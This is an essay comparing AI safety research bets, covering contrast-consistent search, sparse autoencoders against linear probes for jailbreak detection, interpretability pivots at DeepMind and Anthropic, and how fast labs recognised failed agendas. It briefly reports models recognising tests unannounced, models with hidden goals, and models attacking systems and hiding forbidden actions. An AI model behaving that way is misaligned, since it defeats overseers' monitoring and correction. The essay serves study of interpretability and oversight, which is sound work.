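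| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues argued that truth meets these conditions and that few other features of a model are likely to. On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's accuracy when answering directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual text may simply have confused the model, even though the gap made it look as if the model still contained the correct answers it was no longer giving.

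The paper also contained a hint of a problem. A simpler method that ignored consistency and used the direction along which the paired texts differed most scored 70.1%, almost as high as CCS. The loss also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because a probe that labels every true text false and every false text true scores just as well. Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. They acknowledged that they had not tested the method on a model that was actively lying.

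### Why the loss fits any feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach a loss of zero, the best possible score, by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe answers yes by giving 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. If it is odd, the probe does the reverse. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero.

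They also proved a version for the imperfect probes that training produces. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Subtracting each from one gives 0.1 and 0.8. The new pair is exactly as consistent as the old one, but the answer has changed from yes to no. By doing this for chosen questions, someone can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers they like, with the same loss. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

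The theorems do not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could count letters from a model's activity. Many features fit the loss equally well, so the result depends on which one training favours. That feature might still be truth, and Farquhar and colleagues needed experiments to find out whether it was.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In one experiment, the methods had to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones without labels. CCS did this well on ordinary reviews, and so did two simpler methods, one that looks for the direction of greatest variation and one that sorts the data into two clusters. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each review. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs,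 which differed only in the random numbers they started from.

The researchers then tried a more natural test, since real reviews don't end in "Banana". They introduced a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and had her call each review positive or negative at random. All the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In one model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

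In a subtler version, the task was to identify a passage's topic, and the text never gave Alice's opinion on that passage. In the examples before it, Alice answered correctly except about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate, so CCS's extra conditions did not protect it from this error.

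Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film reviews, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the last "positive" or "negative" matched the earlier one. That would explain the failure differently, but the probe would still not be finding truth.

Their more general worry resembles ARC's worry about the human simulator, the reporter that predicts what a person would believe. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the facts. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expected many. If so, adding more consistency conditions to the loss won't solve the problem.

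### Earlier doubts about CCS

Others had doubted CCS before Farquhar and colleagues did. In December 2022, the month the original paper came out, Huben suggested that CCS might find any of several truth-like features, because models can play different roles. In March 2023, Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Emmons pointed out in May that the simpler method was 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns's own results, so the paired texts probably accounted for most of CCS's performance. That summer, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

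Burns and colleagues made this easier by publishing their code and the results for the simpler method. Emmons could make an important criticism just by comparing figures in the paper. The DeepMind researchers added a proof and controlled experiments showing what CCS could find instead of truth. They also discussed the work with Burns, Roger and Emmons before publishing.

Probes that learn from labelled examples have lasted better. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probes a workhorse of the field. Anthropic used one to estimate how often a model called Mythos recognised that it was being tested, and got figures between 8% and 17%. But people can't label what a model knows and they don't, which is the difficulty Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid. Developers also can't safely train a model to lower a probe's score,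 because the network may store the same concept in a different direction. Farquhar and colleagues left open whether it would be harder to find good labels or to do without them.

### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

DeepMind had no stake in CCS, but its interpretability team had put years of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The idea for SAEs came from the difficulty of interpreting single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Networks may instead store concepts as combinations of neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand neurons contain 499,500 such pairs, so a network could represent many more concepts than it has neurons.

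An SAE tries to recover these concepts without being told what they are. It turns the network's activity into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given piece of text, and then rebuilds the original activity from the features that are not. In the version DeepMind used, training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activity) + *λ* × (number of active features),

where *λ* sets how heavily each active feature counts. A large *λ* gives short descriptions that may leave things out, while a small one gives fuller descriptions that are harder to read. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it.

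Conjecture did some of the early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and two papers in 2023 made the method popular. DeepMind's team developed new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete list of the concepts in a model, which researchers could check for dangerous ones such as an intention to deceive.

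By 2025, problems with SAEs were accumulating. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. The underlying problem was that nobody has an independent list of a model's concepts to compare the features with. Researchers had mostly measured success by how accurately SAEs reconstructed the network's activity and how readable the features looked.

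In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind showed that an average readability score can be badly misleading. Suppose 97 of an SAE's 100 features are easy to name but each is active in only one text in 1,000, while the other three are unreadable and active in every text. The usual average rates the SAE 97% readable, but across all the texts, about 97% of the activity comes from the unreadable features. The team recommended weighting each feature by how often it is active.

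### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. Some requests were disguised by a jailbreak, which is text that bypasses a model's safety training. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already make possible something that other methods could not do.

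The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, trained with labels on the network's activity. An SAE probe was also trained with labels but could use only one or a few features. The team expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar data because it could use everything in the activity. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should rely on harmfulness itself, while an ordinary probe might learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

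The experiment used a Gemma 2 model with about nine billion parameters. The data consisted of 4,046 training examples, 1,014 familiar examples for checking the probes, and 3,850 unfamiliar examples, which came from other collections of requests and used different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, the researchers also included requests that sounded harmful but were not. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a prompt in the unfamiliar set might ask for the request in capital letters.

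The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and familiar data, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

A probe using a single feature from the original SAEs could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on the familiar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The gap was often small in absolute terms. The best single feature from an improved SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases, but the SAE probes never matched the baseline overall.

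The researchers also tested what SAEs lose by comparing a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity with one trained on the original activity.

| SAE | Loss of score on familiar data | Loss of score on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Retrained further on chats | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar data but about 16 to 27 times larger on unfamiliar data, so the SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly outside the training set.

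### Checks on the result

To test their own method fairly, the researchers tried to improve its performance. The original SAEs had not learned from real chatbot conversations, so they might have lacked the relevant concepts. The researchers trained new ones from scratch on chats and gave the old ones extra training. Both versions did better, but the extra training closed only about half of the gap. They also tried adding the harmful prompts themselves to the extra training, reading the activity at different points in a prompt, and choosing the features by two different procedures, but the conclusion stayed the same.

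SAEs did unexpectedly help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones appeared to represent question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the linear probe. It might not have done so well without the SAE. Smith and colleagues say this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though they think they could have found the problem by simpler means.

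The team was less sure why the SAEs had done worse than the linear probe. The SAEs may have failed to learn some of the concepts that matter. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a small number of features. The team admitted it was no longer confident that a good SAE should have outperformed the probe.

The team would not have changed direction because of this result alone. But other groups had found that SAEs did worse than baselines at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and the clearest successes involved rather artificial tasks. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. They made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, said the field had probably invested too much in it, and listed other subjects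 they meant to study. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and did not rule out coming back to them.

The team released the work as informal notes because it did not think the material was suitable for a paper. Researchers often leave negative results unwritten, as the survey experiments in political science showed. The forum that published the notes promoted them to more readers, partly because they reported negative results and explained what the team had concluded from them.

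### A wider test on 113 tasks

One task might have been a bad choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 tasks, including spotting front-page headlines and identifying an athlete's sport. Most of the work took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the study is not fully independent of DeepMind's own because two members of DeepMind's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and its leader, Neel Nanda, were co-authors.

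The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they simulated a user who tries every available method on validation data and applies the best one to new test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding a method can lower performance because the new method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

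This procedure prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs on the test data and reporting only the best one, which would make SAEs look better than they are. A real user couldn't choose an SAE this way because they wouldn't know the right answers in advance.

Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage.

| Condition | Range tested | Average result for SAE probes |
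|---|---|---|
| Little training data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels changed | No better than the baseline |
| Changed test data | 8 tasks, with changes such as a different language | Often worse than the baseline |

SAE probes did best on some tasks. In the experiments with little data and unbalanced classes, the imaginary user chose them for as many as 40 tasks, but this made no difference to average performance. A researcher who reported only the most favourable tasks could have made SAE probes look promising.

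The same researchers had been less critical of SAEs in an earlier forum post. Their paper shows that, after they improved the baselines, simple methods gave similar results in three areas where SAEs had seemed to have an advantage: finding accidental patterns in a dataset, detecting wrong labels and combining evidence from several words. The apparent advantage in detecting wrong labels came from a grammar dataset, where a single SAE feature judged sentences about as accurately as the official labels, many of which were wrong. As for accidental patterns, reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe also reveals which one the probe has learned.

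They also investigated why SAE probes performed poorly on changed data. In one task, a probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and dropping the less relevant ones raised the score on changed data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in another. Human-readable features therefore made it possible to improve the probe, but only after it had picked up irrelevant ones.

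### Was this a fair test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiments tested the wrong claim. He argued that even if a perfect SAE listed every concept in a model, its probes might not cope any better with unfamiliar data. In his view, DeepMind had tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That question is interesting, but the answer may be weak evidence about SAEs.

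Nanda replied that the change of direction rested on many results and that the team disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs involved discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

A reader made a related objection. A model may have its own concept, which the reader called "schmarmful", that overlaps with harmfulness 98% of the time but is not quite what people mean by "harmful". An SAE that found this concept would score worse than a linear probe trained on people's labels, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The reader proposed testing SAEs on predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a better test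 of whether an SAE describes the model, though a developer who wants to block harmful requests still needs people's definition.

Strong baseline results can also be evidence that the tasks are poor tests of SAEs. In an Anthropic exercise, SAEs helped researchers discover a hidden goal in a model, but searching the training data by meaning was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that such tasks are easier than researchers had thought, so success on them is weaker evidence for SAEs. He also concluded that tasks on which any kind of interpretability beats other methods are rarer than he had believed. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general.

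Marks thought interpretability was most valuable when no data can separate good behaviour from bad. One of his examples resembled ARC's choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender when guessing their occupation, without any examples that separated the two. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that his example was too easy, not that his argument was wrong. Another reader doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

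### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

On 1 December 2025, the team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. Over the previous year, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific problems on the way to safe general AI. It now wanted to measure its progress with test tasks that stand in for the real problems. Joshua Engels, one of two lead authors on the 113-task study, co-wrote the post.

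The team also adopted a rule it called method minimalism. Researchers should first try simple methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a linear probe, and invent something complicated only if these fail. They should also put a time limit on open-ended exploration. Redwood had learned a similar lesson from its backdoor project. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) mentioned Anthropic's work on a model's awareness of being tested, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's activity worked better than complex methods. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

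Requiring a method to beat a baseline makes failure easier to notice. It could also end some lines of research too early, because a good method may need years of improvement before it beats a well-established one. Whether the rule is worth that risk depends partly on how soon researchers expect to need the results.

### Reassessments in 2026

Work published in 2026 has not revived the original case for SAEs, but one successor does well on the kind of task their defenders had proposed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses a network's activity into ordinary sentences, instead of a list of features, and then rebuilds it. One language model describes the activity, and another tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate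 reconstruction. Subhash Kantamneni, who had co-led the 113-task study, was by then at Anthropic.

Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. The method also beat baselines at investigating models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. It could succeed without access to the training data, whereas the strong baseline in Anthropic's earlier exercise had relied on searching that data. The descriptions can be wrong because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

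Another Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that better features would make a network fully readable. Features must share a limited number of dimensions as they pass through a network, so two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected even though the connection does nothing useful. Someone who read the network's connections like the lines of a computer program would see many that mean nothing. The researchers studied a network with a single layer because useful and accidental connections are hard to tell apart in larger ones.

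Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in an essay of 15 October 2026 that SAEs start from a mistaken idea, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. One famous neuron in an image model responds to animals' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell. If most neurons are like this, people may be able to read them without an SAE.

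In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and put the figure at about 90%. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, these numbers do not measure progress on a single scale. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose. He also worried that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with other neurons. Cammarata called his audit preliminary and promised a technical paper, so it is too early to say whether SAEs were solving the wrong problem.

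### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had pursued full explanation at least as seriously as DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed course over the past year. The team's main aim had been to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they work together. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

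Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of his reasons concern what the company needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's. People who rely on a model's writing may therefore miss more of what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

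So Anthropic's decision is only partly a judgment on its earlier research. Even if full explanation had been going well, the company might have moved people to the more urgent work of investigating misbehaving models. DeepMind's team had a clearer technical reason, because its method had performed worse than a baseline.

Anthropic has kept the part of its interpretability work that turns a model's internal activity into text, and it now monitors deployed models with systems built on such tools. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

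## How long recognition took in each case

MIRI took three or four years to give up on its 2017 programme. Conjecture rejected its first agenda after eight months, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team probably took about two years to lose confidence in sparse autoencoders. MIRI's programme was private and most of the other work was public, so openness may have led to faster recognition, but the bets also differ in many other ways and several of the dates are uncertain.

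### Nine bets and their dates

| Bet | Start | First specific outside objection | Internal recognition | Public acknowledgement | Stated cause | Who found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | 2017 | About November 2018 | During 2020 | December 2020 | Progress too slow, for unknown reasons | MIRI's leaders |
| Conjecture's first agenda | March 2022 | Unknown | By November 2022 | November 2022 | Little practical use, too much polishing | Conjecture, helped by outside reactions |
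| Cognitive emulation | February 2023 | By June 2023 | None known | None known (company closing, March 2026) | None for the idea itself | Nobody so far |
| ELK proposals | December 2021 | ARC was the main critic | From December 2021 | From December 2021 | Counterexamples | Mostly ARC |
| ARC's wider agenda | By November 2022 | By 2025 | None | None | Still open | Still open |
| Injury classifier | Mid-2021 | About May 2022 | By August 2022 | September 2022 | Small model, unsuitable attacks, rare updates | Redwood, pressed by outsiders |
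| Causal scrubbing | Late 2021 | Unknown | About December 2022 | January 2026 | Explanations covered too little | Redwood |
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2022 | December 2022 | Unknown | None known | Training does not single out truth | Outsiders, including DeepMind |
| Sparse autoencoders | Unknown, perhaps 2023 | By March 2025 | By March 2025 | March 2025 | Worse than a linear probe | DeepMind and other groups |

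A reader of Bensinger's forum post objected to MIRI's programme, doubting that any replacement for neural networks would be easy to understand. A month later, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018) objected to MIRI's silence, but silence is not a reason to expect the research to fail.

The bet in the causal scrubbing row is Redwood's interpretability research, whose explanations scored badly when Redwood tested them with causal scrubbing. The test itself worked as intended. Contrast-consistent search was one paper's method, not an organisation's main effort. Its interval is counted from the month of publication, so the true interval is longer.

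Cognitive emulation has no clear start date. Conjecture announced it in February 2023. In *Conjecture: 2 Years* (2024), Leahy wrote that the first ideas dated from late summer 2022, that the company needed another year or so to be certain, and that by February 2024 it was "all in". Depending on the start date, the bet ran for two or three years before Conjecture announced that it was closing.

| Bet | Start to internal recognition | Recognition to acknowledgement | Start to acknowledgement |
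|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | 2–4 years | Under a year | 3–4 years |
| Conjecture's first agenda | At most 8 months | Probably a few months at most | 8 months |
| Cognitive emulation | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict after 2–3 years |
| ELK proposals | Within 17 days for the first four from outsiders | Almost none | Within 17 days for the same four |
| ARC's wider agenda | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict after 4 years |
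| Injury classifier | At most about 14 months | At least 1 month | About 15 months |
| Causal scrubbing | About 1 year | About 3 years | About 4 years |
| Contrast-consistent search | Unknown | Unknown | None known, but refuted by others after 1 year |
| Sparse autoencoders | About 2 years at most, if begun in 2023 | Unknown | 1–2 years, if begun in 2023 |

### Why the intervals are hard to compare

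Conjecture asked whether its work was already producing impressive results, and after eight months the answer was no. ARC could have dropped its agenda years ago by that standard, but it wants to know whether its approach can work at all, which takes much longer to find out.

The intervals measure only how fast a team decided, so a team that abandons a good idea too early also gets a short one. Conjecture admitted that polytopes might still lead to something useful, so its verdict may have been quick but wrong.

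The length of ARC's interval depends on the start date chosen. If ARC learns next year that the agenda it adopted in 2022 has failed, the interval will be four to five years, longer than MIRI's. But ARC has recently developed fairly general methods that can compete with sampling, and counting these as a new bet would give a much shorter interval. An organisation that keeps revising its plan can look quick or slow depending on how an outsider divides its work into bets. Leaving ARC out because it has no verdict would be worse, since that would remove the slowest open case and make recognition under openness look faster than it is.

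### Scores, team size and other plans

Experiments may explain the short intervals better than openness does. The classifier, contrast-consistent search and sparse autoencoders were public, and researchers could score all three. MIRI's programme and cognitive emulation were largely or partly private, and neither had a published score. A secret bet with a clear score would help separate the two explanations, but none of the nine is known to fit that description.

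ARC's wider agenda is public and theoretical, and for most of its life it had no score either. It has gone without a verdict for at least as long as MIRI's private programme did. This suggests that publishing a theory is not enough to bring a quick verdict on it, though the comparison covers only one public programme and one private one.

The discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* shows why such a verdict is slow. Matolcsi had argued that a search for explanations might waste its effort rediscovering Newton's physics. Someone replied that a sceptic could have made a similar objection to ordinary training, since a network has too few parameters to memorise "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact, and it isn't obvious how it would know when to replace them with a theory. Networks learn a great deal anyway. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that no such search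 could work, but it doesn't show that ARC's would. Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter.

Redwood's interpretability work is better evidence that scores matter. The team believed some explanations of networks were good until it had a way to score them. Its researchers, their colleagues and their publishing habits had hardly changed, so the scoring method probably explains much of why the team changed its mind. It was not the only cause, because Greenblatt had become pessimistic through a separate study.

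A score helps only if it measures something people want from the method. The DeepMind team had many scores for sparse autoencoders before 2025, but few measured whether the method was useful.

Conjecture's first agenda does not fit this explanation, because it ended in eight months without a common score. Its small size may have helped. The company began with eight people, and several of the projects were essays, which a writer can drop at once. MIRI, by contrast, had hired engineers specifically for its programme, and some of them left when it ended.

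Team size doesn't explain ARC's case, though. Fewer people work on heuristic explanations than worked on MIRI's programme, yet they have continued for four years. A small team spends little money, so it can also keep a doubtful bet going for longer.

Giving up a plan is easier when another one is ready. Conjecture's staff had the first ideas for cognitive emulation about three months before they published their verdict on the earlier work. DeepMind's researchers also had other subjects in mind, including the changes inside a model during further training and the workings of models that write out their reasoning.

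MIRI had no replacement for its old research programme when it acknowledged failure. It listed three broad possibilities: housing several different approaches, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or reusing insights from the old programme. It also wrote that losing hope in its own research had not made it more hopeful about other people's. A team has good reason to persist with a disappointing bet if every alternative looks bad, which may explain part of MIRI's delay. But MIRI did stop without another plan, and it deserves some credit for that.

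### Failures missing from the comparison

The nine bets are the ones outsiders know about. MIRI ran many other research programmes alongside the 2017 one and kept most of that work private too. Nobody outside knows how many of those programmes failed or how quickly.

The missing cases could make a secretive organisation look slower than it is. Suppose a secretive team drops four small projects after six months each and a large one after 42 months, an average of about 13 months. If the team announces only the large failure, because donors would notice that it had ended, outsiders see 42 months. An open team with the same record would look about three times as fast if it reported all five.

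The error could also go the other way. A secret team may still be working on a bet that an outsider would have refuted years ago, and it would be missing from the data too. Open organisations don't report everything either, as Redwood's unpublished projects show. The data are too incomplete to support an average for either group.

### Comparisons within one organisation

Comparing two bets at the same organisation removes some of these differences. MIRI is an especially useful case because it did public and private theoretical research at the same time, under the same leaders. Its public agenda, which dates from 2014, concerned how an ideal agent would reason. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the private programme as a new angle on the same sort of problem. It warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either.

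MIRI moved its main efforts away from its private research programme after three or four years but continued its public research, which was then about six years old. This suggests that publication was not enough to expose a failing theory. During 2020, MIRI researchers expanded a long public essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and a logic journal published their revised paper on estimation. A MIRI employee reported that Yudkowsky and Soares considered their past alignment research a failure only in 2022 or later, at least seven years after the public agenda began.

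This doesn't show that secrecy made MIRI quicker. The private programme was its largest focus, so its leaders had more reason to ask whether the money was well spent. The programme also included software for testing ideas, and MIRI thought the work gave clearer signs of where to go next than the older mathematics did. Some public lines of research were still producing results in 2020. The comparison is still evidence against the view that publishing a theory soon reveals whether it is worth pursuing.

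Conjecture's two bets suggest the opposite. It judged its mostly public first agenda within eight months, but never published a verdict on cognitive emulation, whose details it partly withheld. In 2024, Leahy made a claim about cognitive emulation that outsiders could have tested. He wrote that such a system would carry out ten simple tasks in order every time, and that if it could do a task once, it could repeat it any number of times without fault.

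That standard is very demanding, because a system that gets each task right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten in a row only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An outsider with access could have run the sequence 300 times. A single failure would have refuted the claim, and 300 successes would have shown with 95% confidence that the sequence failed less than about 1% of the time. Conjecture does not seem to have published such a test, although Leahy said the company was already working with its first business customers.

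Those customers also make the comparison less fair. A company selling a product has commercial reasons to keep its methods private and may change direction because of money. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand summary of Leahy's public statements, funding constraints and competition redirected Conjecture's research in 2025. So secrecy may have hidden a technical failure, or the company may have run out of time before learning whether the idea worked.

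Conjecture's siloed projects would be a better comparison for its public posts, since both existed in 2022. But Conjecture published verdicts only on the posts, so outsiders can't tell how many siloed projects there were or whether they did better or worse.

At ARC, the same people used the same public method to test single ELK proposals and the agenda as a whole. Breaking a proposal took them days or weeks, but there is still no verdict on the agenda after years. Openness cannot explain this difference. A proposal specifies exactly how to train the reporter, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it, whereas the agenda can continue after any particular method fails.

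Redwood's researchers took a similar time to lose confidence in both projects, at most about 14 months for the classifier and about a year for interpretability. Redwood corrected its announcement about the classifier within months. It had made no such announcement about interpretability, and explained its doubts three years later. With only two projects, this may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if publishing claims leads researchers to acknowledge problems sooner after recognizing them, without helping them recognize the problems sooner.

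### What researchers say changed their minds

The clearest account of outside research changing a team's plans comes from DeepMind. Smith and colleagues' own experiment would not have been enough to change their direction, but they also cited "parallel external work". Other groups' negative results on different tasks made it harder to blame the team's own result on an unlucky choice of task. If those groups had kept their results private, DeepMind might have continued for longer, though the team had also noticed many faults in the features.

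Outside comment also helped clarify people's views after the announcement. One reply, apparently from a member of the DeepMind team, compared sparse autoencoders to methods that sort data into groups, which can be useful without finding the "true" concepts inside a model. Marks answered that this helped him see that many people had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model, and that they had good reason to change their minds. He had never shared that hope. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough, partial explanations should already be useful, so the same results affected him less.

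Conjecture reached its verdict partly because experienced researchers showed little interest in its best-known essay. The company also said that talking with interpretability researchers had convinced it that short, unpublished experiments contained a lot of knowledge worth sharing. It promised to publish faster "to gather as many bits of evidence as possible". These statements are good evidence of what Conjecture believed about feedback, but the company had reached its verdict before it could try the new policy.

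ARC has kept its agenda despite thoughtful criticism. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* wanted a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions behind existing interpretability work. An ARC researcher replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. Another ARC researcher conceded much of Matolcsi's case. Neither critic had a decisive counterexample. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and is excited about its chances.

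MIRI credited no outsider with changing its mind about the 2017 programme. Only one former staff member, Kwa, who worked on a later MIRI project, said he would have left sooner if he had heard an outsider's criticism earlier.

### Insiders, critics and other teams

There is only weak evidence that openness helps insiders recognise failure sooner. Researchers at MIRI, Conjecture and Redwood all lost confidence in their own work, whether the projects were public or private. DeepMind's case supports the idea best, because the team said other people's published results mattered. More criticism would plausibly have helped MIRI, but its public research was slow, so it is hard to say by how much.

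Openness helps critics almost by definition, since people can't find a flaw in something they can't read. Huben raised a specific doubt about contrast-consistent search in the month it was published, and a reader used Redwood's own figures to question its classifier's results. MIRI's critics could object to its aims but never to a design. Openness is little guide, however, to whether an organisation will listen to its critics.

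The evidence is strongest for what other teams can learn from a failure. Readers of MIRI's account learned little more than that its programme had been too slow, while Redwood's post gave several possible causes that readers could test. DeepMind wasn't sure why sparse autoencoders had done badly, but outsiders could still propose new tests. Other researchers had already taken one published test, which checks whether sparse autoencoders can remove knowledge from a model, and made it part of a benchmark for future versions.

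This benefit depends on someone writing up the failure, and open organisations sometimes don't. A secret team could also publish a full post-mortem once its project was over. Where a result is published can also affect how much attention it gets. In the discussion of DeepMind's notes, one reader said their team had compared simple methods in 2023. The team found that linear probes were excellent classifiers, but that subtracting the average activity for one group of texts from the average for another worked well for both classifying text and steering a model. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper. The reader thought in hindsight that they deserved more attention, since interpretability researchers had underrated such baselines for years.

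## Outside checks that stop short of full publication

A team has good reason to delay publishing a result that might help someone build dangerous AI sooner, because publication cannot be undone and the team can still release the result later.

Leaving out details doesn't always remove the risk. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished harmful data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from ideas that are dangerous even in outline. He also described attention hazards, in which someone makes a known fact more dangerous by pointing it out. Conjecture's wish to hide its interest in a published training method concerns this last kind of hazard.

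Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publication adds little danger if attackers would soon have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders if a fix exists and they can spread it quickly, as software companies often can by sending a patch to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers should not simply copy the openness of computer security, because some harmful uses of AI have no such patch. A faster way to train networks is also a difficult case, because no patch can protect against it.

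### Alignment research that advanced capabilities

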